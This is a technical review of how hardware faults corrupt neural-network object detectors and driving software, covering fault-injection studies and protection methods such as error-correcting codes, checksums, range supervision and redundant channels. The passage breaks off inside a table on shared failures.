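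Faults in the circuits that run a detector cause failures at different rates. In *The Reliability of YOLO Object Detection on the AMD Versal*, Brown (2026) injected faults into the programmable logic of a commercial chip, where a flipped configuration bit can change the circuit. Up to 9% of these faults made the system hang or silently corrupted its output, depending on the accelerator's configuration and the size of the network. On the same chip, 2.55% of random configuration faults affected a separate YOLO design. These percentages aren't comparable with those for flipped weights, because the faults and the number of vulnerable bits are different.

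### Ghosts that persist

A ghost may have no effect on the car unless it stays in view long enough to look like a real obstacle. Qutub and colleagues tested whether permanent faults cause such lasting ghosts, using YOLOv3 and a 126-frame Lyft video from a front camera (4.2 seconds at 30 frames per second). They injected 1,000 faults into activations and 1,000 into weights, one at a time, and kept each fault in place for the whole video. Each fault held one exponent bit at 1. They then scaled the results to represent faults in any of the 32 bits.

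The researchers counted a pixel as part of a persistent ghost if ghosts had covered it in at least 10 of the last 15 frames. Fifteen frames last half a second, which they took as the critical time for reacting to a false target. To allow for movement, they also counted a pixel if a ghost had been present often enough within 50 pixels of it.

Persistent ghosts appeared with 1.8% of activation faults and 3% of weight faults. Persistent ghosts covering more than 15% of the image appeared with 0.9% and 2.9%, respectively, so nearly all of those from weight faults were large. A weight with its top exponent bit stuck at 1 produced a persistent ghost 96% of the time. Dividing 96% by the 32 bits in a weight gives 3%, so that one bit accounts for almost all the persistent ghosts from weight faults.

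Persistent loss of real objects was much less common. When it happened, up to about 64% of the area of the correctly detected objects could disappear from the output.

The test covered only one detector and one short video, and it left out bits stuck at 0, which the researchers expected to be harmless. If they are right, and real faults are equally likely to hold a bit at 0 or 1, the shares for all stuck bits would be about half as large. A single stuck bit is also unlike most of the corruptions that Tung and colleagues found in a graphics processor.

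A soft error can also cause a lasting failure. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (2026) describes an image classifier running on a real chip in a proton beam. In one run, the first 61 predictions were correct. The next 39 were all "bird", although the images kept changing and none showed a bird. At 23 to 24 milliseconds per image, the failure lasted about 0.9 seconds. A particle had apparently corrupted something that the chip did not refresh between images. Every indicator of the system's availability stayed normal, and the operating system logged no error.

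### How driving software absorbs a brief error

In a conventional driving system, the detector's boxes go to tracking software, which links detections of the same object from frame to frame. A tracker can require several detections before it accepts a new object, so a false detection that lasts one frame never reaches the planner. If the detector misses an already tracked car for one frame, the tracker can keep predicting the car's position from its earlier speed and direction. At 100 km/h and 40 frames per second, the vehicle travels only about 0.7 metres per frame.

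Sensor fusion compares or combines measurements from different sources, such as cameras and radar. A common method is the Kalman filter, which updates each estimate by

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction),

where *K* is between 0 and 1 and depends on how reliable the measurement is compared with the prediction. Suppose a car stays 40 metres ahead, *K* is 0.2 and one corrupted frame puts the car at 10 metres. The estimate drops to 34 metres, then climbs back towards 40 as correct measurements arrive. If the error continues, the estimate after *n* frames is 10 + 30 × 0.8^*n* metres. After 15 frames it is about 11 metres, and the filter has almost fully adopted the wrong distance. A radar that still measures 40 metres could prevent this, provided that the fusion software does not trust the camera too much.

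The last stage is control, which turns the planned path into steering, throttle and brake commands. Controllers usually smooth these commands, so one bad plan has little effect on the car's motion before the next plan replaces it.

In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) injected 5,000 random faults into two industrial driving systems, NVIDIA's DriveAV and Baidu's Apollo, and none caused a safety hazard. Among the single-bit flips, 1.93% silently corrupted a driving command, but the system recovered every time. The researchers attributed this resilience to the fast refresh rate of 60 to 100 updates a second, the Kalman filters, the smoothing of commands and the room for error in many driving situations.

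Zero hazards in 5,000 trials means, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 0.06% of such faults are hazardous. This result does not cover flipped weights that stay wrong from frame to frame, which Jha and colleagues did not test because they assumed that error-correcting codes protected the memory. They also expected backup systems to handle the 7.35% of injections that made the system crash or hang.

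The team used a statistical model of the driving system to choose which faults to inject and when, in order to find the dangerous cases. They defined the safety margin as the distance the car could travel without a collision minus its stopping distance. In one scene, another car changed lanes and cut this margin from 20 metres to 2, and a faulty throttle command then led to a collision.

The model selected 561 of 98,400 candidate faults, and 460 of those proved hazardous in simulation. All 460 occurred in 68 of 7,200 scenes. These faults forced a variable to its highest or lowest value, so they were harsher than typical bit flips, but their concentration in less than 1% of the scenes shows how much a vehicle's surroundings affect whether a fault is hazardous.

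### Which perception errors cause collisions?

Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025), in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, put errors directly into the information that perception sends to the control software, bypassing the neural network. They ran 18,356 simulations of a car crossing a junction without traffic lights while five other cars crossed its path. In 9,661 runs, they switched on one of six kinds of error with a set probability. The other 8,695 runs had only ordinary sensor errors, and roughly 1% of them ended in a collision.

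In this scene, missing a vehicle multiplied the odds of a collision by 5.2, and detecting one that wasn't there multiplied them by 2.23. An AP score does not reflect that difference. The effect also depended heavily on which vehicle the error affected. Errors about the first crossing car multiplied the odds by about 6, while errors about the third reduced them to a quarter of the normal level.

Longer-lasting errors also raised the odds of a collision more. Intermittent errors, which the simulator switched on at random from one 14.5-millisecond cycle to the next, multiplied the odds by 2.34, and permanent errors, which lasted for the whole run, multiplied them by 3.86. The second figure understates the danger of a lasting error, because the simulator decided once per run whether to activate it, with probabilities from 1% to 50%. On average, only about 18% of runs in the permanent-error condition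 contained an error. Across both types, activation probabilities of 1% and 5% had no statistically significant effect on collisions, while 50% multiplied the odds by 8.53.

The study's other main result is less convincing. Nascimento and colleagues found that permanent errors reduced the average minimum distance to another vehicle by 1.73 metres, from 8.62 metres. But if only 18% of the runs contained an error, the average could fall by at most 1.57 metres, even if the distance in every affected run fell to zero. Some other difference between the two sets of simulations must have contributed. The collision results look sounder, because the odds of a collision at the lowest error probabilities were close to normal.

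*FaultGene* (Yuan and Kurdahi, October 2026) tested driving software on real embedded computers connected to a simulated road. The perception network combined several cameras into a view from above, a second network planned the path and a conventional controller drove the car. The tests flipped one, three or five bits in the processor registers used by each stage. Faults in control reduced the success rate most, followed by faults in planning and then perception. This order makes sense for brief errors, because a wrong steering command reaches the wheels without passing through a later filter. The tests provide little evidence about corrupted perception weights, which would produce new errors in every frame.

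The same study shows how discarding a frame when software detects a fault can affect driving. With 10% of camera frames missing, the car followed another vehicle successfully in about 94% of runs but completed only about 55% of overtaking manoeuvres. The cameras delivered 10 frames a second, so each lost frame left a longer gap than it would at 40.

### Weight faults in driver-assistance software

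In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied corrupted weights that persist while the car drives, a combination the 2019 work left out. They tested their method, STAFI, on OpenPilot, which steers, accelerates and brakes under a driver's supervision. OpenPilot's main network estimates the lane lines, the vehicle ahead and the path the car should take.

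The simulation was closed-loop, meaning each command moved the simulated car and changed what the camera recorded next. A test on stored images cannot show this effect, because the next image is the same however the car steers. The car began each run at 35 miles per hour, 50 metres behind another vehicle. The four scenarios were a curve, a slowdown at a junction, a full stop and another car cutting in. Each strategy required 400 one-minute runs, with 20 runs for each of five fault types in each scenario.

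Schmedding and colleagues counted billions of possible pairs of bit flips in OpenPilot's weights, too many to test. STAFI therefore searches for pairs that strongly distort the planned path and introduces them when the traffic situation is already risky. The table compares STAFI's results with those from other choices of bits and timing.

| Flipped weight bits | Timing | Unsafe following distance | Lane departure | Forward collision | Side collision |
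|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random pair | Random | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Selected pair | Random | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
| Selected pair | Risky moments | 42.25% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

The choice of bits mattered far more than the timing. Flipping the selected bits at a random moment still caused a collision in most runs, because the corrupted weights kept affecting the car until the end of the run. Tracking and smoothing cannot remove an error that recurs in every frame and always pushes the path in the same direction.

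These percentages show how much damage the worst pairs of flips found by the search can do, not the risk from a random pair. The random pairs tested did almost no harm, but they understate the risk because Zhao and colleagues flipped only sign bits, which changes a weight by at most twice its size. If two flips were spread evenly over all 32 bit positions, about one pair in 16 would hit a top exponent bit, where most of the harmful weight faults in the detector experiments occurred.

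The study used double flips because common error-correcting memory repairs single flips but can only detect double ones. Schmedding and colleagues note that the program stops when the memory detects a double flip. The simulated collisions therefore apply to cars whose memory lacks this protection, or whose software keeps running despite the detected error.

The simulations did not include a driver who could take over. In the runs that targeted selected bits at risky times, the first hazard occurred after 3.64 seconds on average, and after only 1.32 seconds for one kind of steering fault. Times this short matter for the controllability score in ISO 26262.

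Zhao and colleagues repeated part of the study on OpenPilot 0.10.3, which has a redesigned network and 16-bit weights. Selected flips led to an unsafe following distance in 35% of runs, lane departures in 50% and forward collisions in 27.5%. There were no side collisions, but this test used only two scenarios and flips chosen to cause acceleration.

### End-to-end driving models

Some newer systems use one network to turn camera images directly into driving commands. They don't produce a separate list of objects, so average precision does not apply, and they may have no tracker to reject an object that isn't there. OpenPilot is partway to this design because its network both proposes a path and detects the vehicle ahead. Yuan and Kurdahi also tested PilotNet, a simple network that steers from camera images, but only with missing frames. Its success rate in sharp curves fell from about 98%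 when 1% of frames were missing to 85% when 10% were missing.

The closest recent evidence on bit flips comes from robots. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines networks that turn images and written instructions into robot movements. In one set of simulated tasks, 300 random flips did no harm, while three selected flips reduced the success rate from 88% to zero. The weights were 8-bit integers, which limit how far one flip can change a weight, but this limit does not protect a network against the worst combinations of flips. Models that generated movements by a different method needed roughly 100 to 300 selected flips to fail, which suggests that the design of the output stage strongly affects fault tolerance.

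## How can corrupted values be caught while the network runs?

Engineers can check for corrupted values in memory, in the arithmetic, in the output of each layer and in the final list of detected objects. Error-correcting codes protect stored bits well, and checksums can verify most of the arithmetic with a moderate slowdown. Every check misses some parts of the chip or some kinds of error, so safety-critical designs combine several. These designs must also catch errors early enough for the vehicle to respond.

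### Parity and error-correcting codes

Parity adds one bit to each stored word and sets it so that the total number of 1s is even. If a particle flips one bit, the total becomes odd and the memory reports an error. Parity can't show which bit flipped, and it misses any even number of flips.

An error-correcting code stores several check bits, each covering a different group of data bits. If one bit flips, the combination of failed checks identifies it, so the memory can flip it back. The common version, which repairs single flips and detects double ones, typically adds 8 check bits to every 64 data bits, or 12.5% more memory. Three or more flips in one word can escape detection or lead to a wrong repair.

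Azizimazreah, Gu and colleagues, in *Tolerating Soft Errors in Deep Learning Accelerators with Reliable On-Chip Memory Designs*, warn that multiple flips become more likely as circuits shrink, because the charge from one particle can spread to neighbouring cells. Error-correcting codes also slow every read and write. The team instead designed a hardened memory cell that protects stored zeros most strongly, since most values in a network are zero and flips from 0 to 1 do the most damage. In simulations, the cell prevented 99.99% of the wrong outputs that soft errors would have caused.

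Memory takes up about 75% of the Eyeriss accelerator, but the rest of such a chip needs protection too. Syed and colleagues note that the multiply-and-add units have no error-correcting codes. The NVIDIA study *Making Convolutions Resilient via Algorithm-Based Error Detection Techniques* (Hari, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) concludes that codes on the main memories typically fall short of even ASIL B when all sources of hardware error are counted. Logic circuits contribute many of the intermittent and permanent faults, and adding codes to every small buffer would take up a lot of chip area.

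Weights can also be protected without extra memory. *Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters* (2025) measures how many errors each bit position can tolerate before accuracy drops, then builds a parity check into the weights. The lowest bits of a floating-point weight affect its value so little that one of them can store parity instead.

### Checksums on stored weights

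A checksum over all the weights can find corruption that the memory's built-in error checking missed. Before deployment, engineers compute a short number from the weights, such as a 32-bit cyclic redundancy code. Software in the vehicle repeats the calculation at intervals and compares the results. If they differ, it reloads the weights from a protected copy. A random corruption has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of leaving a 32-bit code unchanged.

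The checksum needs almost no memory, but software has to read every weight to calculate it. ResNet-50's weights occupy 100 megabytes, which takes 10 milliseconds to read at 10 gigabytes per second. That is 40% of the time available for each frame at 40 frames a second. Checking 1% of the weights during each frame takes only 0.1 milliseconds, but checking all of them then takes 2.5 seconds. In the OpenPilot simulations, one kind of steering fault caused a hazard after 1.32 seconds on average, so this schedule could be too slow.

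### Self-tests for permanent faults

A damaged multiplier leaves the stored weights intact, so a weight checksum can't find it. A self-test runs a fixed input through the hardware and compares the result with a stored correct answer. Skoglund and colleagues include such test patterns among the checks for an AI component, to find outputs that are offset or stuck at a plausible value. In a system that processes 40 frames a second, one test image a second would use about a fortieth of the computing time. Such a test could have exposed the classifier that output "bird" 39 times in a row in a proton beam, if the test image showed something other than a bird.

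A self-test finds a fault only if the fault has an effect during the test. Many of the defects that Mitra and colleagues describe cause errors only rarely or under certain conditions. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), a study of faulty data-centre machines, found that the error rate depended on how heavily the chip was being used. So a defective chip could easily pass a short test at start-up, when it is cool and idle.

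The aviation guidance that Daniels summarises recommends repeating any failed built-in test to confirm the failure. This avoids replacing a healthy computer because of one soft error, but it could also miss an intermittent defect unless the system records the first failure. The guidance also recommends rewriting the processor's configuration registers often. This clears soft errors that leave the weights intact but would otherwise persist from frame to frame.

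### Checking a matrix multiplication

Software usually carries out a network's main calculations as matrix multiplications. Algorithm-based fault tolerance, which Huang and Abraham introduced in 1984, checks these without repeating them. It checks that the column sums of the product equal the column sums of the first matrix multiplied by the second matrix, as they should if the multiplication is correct.

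If matrix *A* has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and matrix *B* has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The column sums of *A* are 4 and 6. Multiplying them by *B* gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72, which match the column sums of the product. Likewise, multiplying *A* by the row sums of *B*, 11 and 15, gives 41 and 93, which match the row sums of the product.

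Now suppose a bit worth 16 flips in the entry 43 and turns it into 59.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Actual row sum | Expected row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 59 | 50 | 109 | 93 |
| Actual column sum | 78 | 72 | | |
| Expected column sum | 62 | 72 | | |

The sums for row 2 and column 1 are both 16 too high, so the error is where they cross, and subtracting 16 from that value repairs it. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) finds the column from row sums alone by adding a second sum for each row, with the columns multiplied by 1, 2, 3 and so on. Dividing the error in the weighted sum by the error in the plain sum gives the column number. In row 2 both errors are 16, so the faulty value is in column 1. An error of 16 in column 2 would have made the weighted sum 32 too high.

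Multiplying two matrices of 1,000 rows and columns takes a billion multiplications, and checking the column sums of the result takes only a million more, plus some additions.

The repair works only if each row contains a single error. Hari and colleagues found no evidence that real hardware faults usually meet this condition, and in NVIDIA's open-source accelerator a bit flip in one input register corrupts 16 activations. They therefore use checksums only to detect errors and rerun the computation to correct them.

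A checksum can catch corrupted values in a convolutional layer. Engineers add up all of the layer's filters (its small grids of weights) to make one extra filter. If there is no fault, applying this filter to the input gives the same result as adding up the layer's normal outputs. Engineers can make the extra filter before deployment, so the check also catches weights that change later. If the car made the filter from weights that were already corrupted, the two results would agree and the check would miss the fault.

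In the team's fault-injection and particle-beam tests, the checks caught every transient error that corrupted a convolution's output, not counting corruption that happened after the check finished. The checks don't cover activation functions, because the rule holds only for sums and products. For example, ReLU turns −3 and 5 into 0 and 5, which add to 5, but applying ReLU to −3 + 5 gives 2.

### Why rounding forces a tolerance

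With integers, the two sums match exactly if the checksum has enough bits to avoid overflow. Hari and colleagues calculate that 64 bits are enough for practical 8-bit networks. Floating-point sums can differ even on healthy hardware because the computer rounds after each step. For example, the 16-bit format bfloat16 cannot represent 257, so 256 + 1 rounds to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again, but adding the two 1s first gives 258.

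A floating-point check must therefore ignore small differences. Too tight a tolerance causes false alarms on healthy chips, while too loose a tolerance lets real errors pass. The traditional formula for the tolerance multiplies the number of terms in each sum by the format's rounding error, and it is valid only if the result is at most 0.01. For sums of 4,096 terms, the result is about 0.0005 in 32-bit floating point but about 32 in bfloat16, according to *Calibrating the Checksum* (Khosla, 2026).

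Khosla instead set the tolerance from measurements. The study recorded about 80 million row differences from fault-free multiplications on one graphics processor, then extrapolated to a tolerance that would give one false alarm per million multiplications. Khosla then flipped bits in the multiplication results. The table shows the share of cases that the check detected.

| Bits that flip | One flip | Four flips |
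|---|---|---|
| Sign | 78% | 100% |
| Upper four exponent bits | 83% | 100% |
| Lower four exponent bits | 69% | 98% |
| Upper four fraction bits | 5% | 12% |
| Lower three fraction bits | 0% | 0% |

The check caught 76% of single exponent flips, short of the 90% target Khosla had set in advance. The misses were changes too small to distinguish from rounding. In this test's random matrices, a typical entry has a size of about 21, and the check tolerates changes of up to about 13. A sign flip changes an entry by twice its size, so the check misses it if the entry is smaller than about 6.5. Roughly a quarter of the entries are that small, which fits the 22% of sign flips that the check missed. The enormous values that cause most of the damage in a network are far above the tolerance.

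Even one false alarm per million multiplications is a lot for a car. A network that performs 50 multiplications per image at 40 images a second would raise a false alarm about every eight minutes. That is acceptable if the system responds by repeating one layer, but not if the car stops on the motorway.

Gao and colleagues calculate a separate tolerance for each row from its average, largest and smallest values. In their tests, this produced no false alarms and caught every flip in the top five exponent bits of bfloat16 matrices. They also found that checking a result before the chip rounds it to 16 bits makes the check about 1,000 times more sensitive, but checking that early requires changing the multiplication software.

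Comparisons involving infinity or NaN need special care. Testing whether a NaN exceeds a limit always returns false, so a simple check can miss the most obvious errors. A mistake of this kind in Khosla's first analysis lowered some detection rates by up to 14 percentage points.

### Checksum costs and results on faulty machines

Checksums add few calculations, but moving the data takes time. In the NVIDIA study, checksums increased the number of operations by less than 7% but the running time by 6% to 23%. The team estimated part of the running time because it could not modify the convolution software. Running everything twice would add at least 100%.

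Later designs reduced the running time that checking adds for some networks. *Arithmetic-Intensity-Guided Fault Tolerance for Neural Network Inference on GPUs* (2021) presents a way to choose a checking method for each layer, based on whether calculation or data movement limits the layer's speed. This cut the added running time from 17% to 4.6% for one small network and from 5.3% to 3.5% for a large image classifier. Gao and colleagues' method added about 12% to running time on average on Huawei's Ascend chips.

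*Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) tests detection and repair in a working 8-bit language model. The researchers injected faults into the 32-bit running totals, which were also the most sensitive registers in Jonckers and colleagues' accelerator. Without protection, 20 of 27 faults silently corrupted the results. The protection software repaired all 30 faults injected while it was running, and the model produced exactly the right text but ran 30.4% slower. The test used a single prompt, so it shows that the method works in a complete system but gives only a rough idea of its reliability.

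Results are much weaker on hardware with real defects. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* tested checksums on 15 machines known to be defective. The checksums flagged errors frequently on only one machine and rarely or never on the others. The errors may have been too small to exceed the tolerance or may have occurred outside the matrix multiplications. The checks also reduced the load on the chips, which may have made errors rarer. These were data-centre machines using 32-bit floating point, so the result does not transfer directly to 8-bit vehicle chips. It still means that detection rates for injected bit flips are weak evidence of how well checksums detect manufacturing defects.

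### Range supervision

Range supervision checks for implausibly large or small values. Engineers run the trained network without faults on many ordinary images and record the lowest and highest activation in each layer. In the vehicle, software compares each activation with these bounds and replaces any value outside them.

Suppose a layer's upper bound is 10 and a fault changes an activation from 2 to 1,026. Clamping replaces the corrupted value with 10, and the alternative is to set it to zero. Both results are wrong, but they are close enough to 2 that the network will often still give the right answer.

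*A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) introduced Ranger, which clamps out-of-range values to recorded bounds. The bounds came from 20% of the training images, and recording them took about an hour for the largest network tested. Ranger also applies each bound to the steps after the activation function, such as pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small area. Without this, a corrupted value of 1,026 could pass into a later layer with a bound of 1,000 and still cause serious errors there.

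Across six image classifiers, Ranger reduced the share of faults that silently corrupted the answer from 14.92% to 0.44%. For two networks that steer a car, the share fell from 23.76% to 2.49%. In one example, a fault changed the steering angle from 156.58° to −46.47°, and with Ranger the angle was 156.91°. Ranger increased the number of operations by 0.53% and the average running time by about 2.4%, and it did not reduce accuracy on fault-free hardware.

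Chen and colleagues tested just ten images per network and assumed that memory had its own protection. They also reported that checksums cover only about 30% of silent corruptions, against 97% for Ranger. But they estimated the 30% from a study that had injected faults only into convolutions, and the figure depends on how they spread faults across the network. Hari and colleagues report that convolutions make up over 90% of the computation, so checksums could cover much more than this comparison suggests.

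Hoang, Hanif and Shafique (2019), in *FT-ClipAct*, had earlier proposed setting large activations to zero to limit damage from weight faults. They initially set each layer's threshold to its highest recorded activation, then searched for a lower threshold that gave the best accuracy over a range of fault rates. AlexNet classified 72.8% of images correctly on fault-free hardware. When one weight bit in two million was corrupted, its accuracy was 69.36% with this protection and 51.16% without it.

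The better replacement for an out-of-range value depends on the fault. Geissler and colleagues found that setting values to zero worked much better than clamping for weight faults, particularly in VGG-16 and AlexNet. A corrupted weight can push many activations out of range at once, and clamping leaves them all at the maximum. For activation faults, both methods worked well in most networks.

Replacing an out-of-bounds value with zero is riskier than clamping it when the value is genuine. In VGG-16, fault-free values exceeded Ranger's bounds for 5 of 50,000 images. Clamping these values did no harm, but when Chen and colleagues set them to zero instead, three of the five images were mislabeled. Geissler and colleagues avoided this problem by confirming that no fault-free test image produced values beyond their bounds.

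Tighter bounds catch more faults but interfere more with normal operation. When Chen and colleagues lowered the bounds of one steering network to cover 99.9% of recorded values, steering errors of more than 120° fell from 2.23% of faulty runs to 0.27%, but the average steering error without faults rose from 2.65° to 2.88°.

*FitAct* (2021) sets a separate bound for each neuron instead of one for each layer. On VGG-16, it kept accuracy acceptable with one bit in 100,000 corrupted, whereas Ranger lost accuracy above one in ten million and clipping lost it above one in a million. Even the lowest of these rates is high for soft errors, since it means 80 simultaneous flips in a network with 25 million 32-bit weights.

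### Transformers and 8-bit networks

Checking only the activation functions is not enough for transformers. In a convolutional layer, a corrupted value affects only nearby parts of the image at first, but a transformer's attention layers spread the damage across the whole image immediately. Attention's large matrix multiplications also have no ReLU after them where engineers could place a check.

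Syed and colleagues added bounds to the linear layers inside the attention blocks. In the object detector DINO-DETR, setting out-of-range values to zero reduced faulty detections caused by activation faults to nearly 0%, and those caused by weight faults to less than about 3%. The related detector Lite-DETR needed zeroing after activation functions and clamping in the attention layers, which reduced faulty detections caused by activation faults from 4.5% to 0.5%. The right correction varies even between similar transformers, so engineers have to test each network.

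Range supervision probably adds less protection to 8-bit networks. Hari and colleagues describe how the chip calculates each result at higher precision and then clamps anything too large for 8 bits. This clamping already acts like Ranger, so a separate check helps only if its bound is well below the format's maximum. Chen and colleagues expected Ranger to remain effective with 8-bit numbers, but the smallest format they tested was 16-bit fixed point, where Ranger reduced silent corruptions from 15.11% to 0.93%.

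### What range checks miss

A range check can't detect a corrupted value that stays within the bounds. This rarely matters in floating-point image classifiers, because nearly all the harmful bit flips that Geissler and colleagues injected pushed a value out of range. Real defects can behave differently. In Tung and colleagues' simulations, many corrupted values were zeros, which a range check would accept.

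Checks on values can also miss a faulty control circuit, which can skip work or write correct values to the wrong place while every number still looks normal. Chen and colleagues left these faults out because control logic occupies little of the chip, but control logic contributed most to the failure rate in He and colleagues' tests. Watchdog timers can catch a program that stalls, but not one that finishes on time with its data in the wrong order.

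Unusual but genuine inputs can trigger the check even when the hardware has no fault. At 40 frames a second, five cases in 50,000 would mean one about every four minutes. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that rare inputs or a larger test set could change a recorded maximum. The study concerns language models, but the same reasoning applies to camera images. A strange scene could trigger the check when the car most needs an accurate answer, and setting a strong response to zero might make the network miss the object that caused it.

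### Monitors outside the network

Software can also check whether the network's final output makes physical sense. If a detected car jumps from 40 metres away to 10 metres between two frames at 40 frames a second, its apparent speed is 1,200 metres per second, so the measurement must be wrong. This check needs very little computing time and works whatever caused the error. But it can't catch a falsely detected object that stays in one plausible place, or a pedestrian the network missed entirely.

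Comparing sensors helps catch lasting errors. ISO 26262 lists several checks of this kind, which Skoglund and colleagues apply to a battery-charge estimator. The system can compare redundant inputs, look for measurements that stop agreeing over time, or reject values that are impossible given other data. If a camera network detects a truck where radar measures no object, the network's output may be wrong. This check requires an additional sensor, which has its own errors, and works only where both sensors have a clear view.

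Some monitors use machine learning. *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI* (Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues, 2026) describes one that learns the normal patterns in laser-scanner data and flags anything it cannot reproduce. It needs 98 kilobytes of memory and reached 90.2% accuracy on driving data with artificial anomalies. That accuracy is too low for it to act alone, because an error in one frame out of ten would mean four mistakes a second at 40 frames a second. The test also used unusual sensor data rather than hardware faults.

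In a "safety cage", a simple conventional monitor can block or limit an AI component's output. The pattern is well established, and in 2025 Skoglund and colleagues proposed it as the natural place to connect ISO 26262 with ISO/PAS 8800. Their battery monitor is one example. A cage can take over all the safety requirements only if it can intervene in every failure mode of the AI component.

This condition is hard to meet in driving. A cage could apply the brakes whenever radar detects an obstacle within the car's stopping distance, even if the camera network misses it. But a cage that can only add braking can't prevent an emergency stop for an obstacle that isn't there, which could cause a rear-end collision. To prevent that, the cage would also need authority to reject braking commands, and then an error in the cage could itself cause a crash.

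### Responding in time

In ISO 26262, the fault-tolerant time interval is the time between a fault and the hazard it could cause. The system must both detect the fault and respond to it within that interval. The half-second limit that Qutub and colleagues used for false targets is equal to 20 frames at 40 frames a second.

The quickest response is to correct the value in place, as clamping does. The network can also be rerun, but the schedule often has no room for a complete rerun. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a car must process a frame every 33 milliseconds and its detector takes 25.5, which leaves 7.5 milliseconds. A second full run would finish 18 milliseconds late. With a check after each layer, the system can repeat only the affected layer, which would take about half a millisecond if the network had 50 layers with equal run times. The car could also discard the frame and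 rely on its tracking software until the next one.

Rerunning the calculation works for soft errors in activations. If a weight is corrupt, the second run will normally give the same wrong answer, so the software has to reload the weights first. If the hardware has permanent damage, the calculation has to move to another processor. When an error returns, the system therefore needs to try the next remedy quickly instead of repeating the same calculation until time runs out.

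For cases where local recovery fails, Hari and colleagues suggest a degraded mode of operation, and Geissler and colleagues mention an alternative classifier or an emergency stop. Braking from 100 km/h at 6 metres per second squared takes about 4.6 seconds and 64 metres, during which the car still has to steer and avoid other traffic. A driverless car needs some form of perception throughout, so it cannot depend entirely on the processor that has just failed.

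An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so a flight-critical function has to pass to another computer after a fault. The handover can also be dangerous, and the A320 upset of October 2025 probably happened during one. A traffic detector that only assists the pilot can instead switch itself off and display a warning, as long as the pilot has time to take over the search.

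## How much safety does running several copies add?

Running the same network on separate hardware and comparing the results can catch almost any hardware fault that changes the output, including the control faults that range checks and checksums miss. With three copies, the system can also keep working when one is faulty, because the other two outvote it. The gain in safety would be very large if the copies failed independently, but it is limited by causes that affect every copy at once. Copies of the same network also share all the mistakes it makes when the hardware works correctly.

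### Comparing two channels

A channel is a complete set of hardware and software that can perform a function by itself. In a two-channel design, a comparator checks whether the outputs match. If one channel reports a car at 40 metres and the other reports it at 10, at least one of them is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. The system has to reject both results, repeat the calculation or switch to a backup.

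In lockstep, two cores inside a processor run the same instructions on the same data, and a circuit compares their outputs at every step. Automotive IQ's *The first level-3 automated vehicle is on the road* also lists delayed lockstep, in which one core runs slightly behind the other. A brief voltage droop then hits the two cores at different points in the program, so it is unlikely to cause the same error in both.

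According to Arm's *Comparing lock step redundant execution versus split lock technologies*, lockstep has worked well for years in microcontrollers and simpler processors. Faster processors are harder to keep in step because they are more complex and their timing is less predictable. The alternative is to run the program twice on separate cores and compare the finished outputs on a small, highly reliable processor called a safety island. Doran et al. (2021), in *Dependable neural networks*, argue that separate graphics processors suit this second method and that programmable logic chips suit both.

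Two chips running the same 8-bit network should produce identical results, but floating-point results can differ slightly if the chips add numbers in a different order. Full duplication doubles the hardware, so Tyagi and colleagues duplicated only the most sensitive blocks of the Ethos-U55.

### Voting between three channels

With three channels, a voter can accept any result that at least two of them share. As Daniels explains, a bit flip affects only one channel, and the other two outvote it. For a measurement, the voter can take the middle value. If the channels report a car at 40, 41 and 10 metres, the voter passes on 40. The odd value also identifies the faulty channel, which the system can then restart or switch off. The voter can also fail, so designers keep it very simple or build more than one.

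Another design uses two lockstep pairs. If the cores in one pair disagree, that pair shuts down and the other takes over. *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems* (Julitz, Tordeux and Löwer, 2022) treats lockstep processors as components of larger voting designs of this kind.

### Stopping safely or continuing to work

Comparing two channels is enough where the system can safely stop if they disagree. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two such systems. On railways around Gothenburg, signals turn red if two separately written programs disagree. On the Airbus A310, two programs on different microprocessors control the wing slats and flaps. If their outputs differ by more than a set threshold, the system disconnects after a fixed delay, and the crew can land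 using backup procedures.

Engineers call these designs fail-safe. A fail-operational design keeps performing its function after a fault, and a fail-degraded design continues with reduced performance. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues proposed formal definitions in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (2021) because automotive papers, and largely the standards too, used the terms without defining them.

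Fail-safe designs are not enough for flight controls, which must work until landing, or for driverless cars, which still need perception while they brake. Plinke and Braasch argue that, with no driver to take over, a self-driving vehicle must keep operating safely after a fault until it reaches a state of minimum risk. A car may need only seconds or minutes to get there, while an aircraft may be hours from landing, so a car can use a simpler backup.

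### The arithmetic of shared failures

Suppose each of three channels has a probability *p* of 10^−5 of failing in any given hour, which is 10,000 FIT. A two-out-of-three voter fails if two or more channels fail in the same hour. There are three possible pairs, so the probability is

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 3*p*² = 3 × 10^−10.

This is 0.3 FIT, comfortably below the limit of 10^−9 for a catastrophic failure condition in an airliner. Now suppose that a share *β* of each channel's failures, here 1%, comes from causes that affect all three channels together. The probability becomes

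*βp* + 3[(1 − *β*)*p*]² ≈ 10^−7 + 3 × 10^−10.

The shared failures alone come to 100 FIT, which is 100 times the aviation limit and 10 times the ASIL D limit. The table shows the effect on other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Event | Probability per hour, independent channels | Probability per hour, 1% of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | Channel fails | 10^−5 | 10^−5 |
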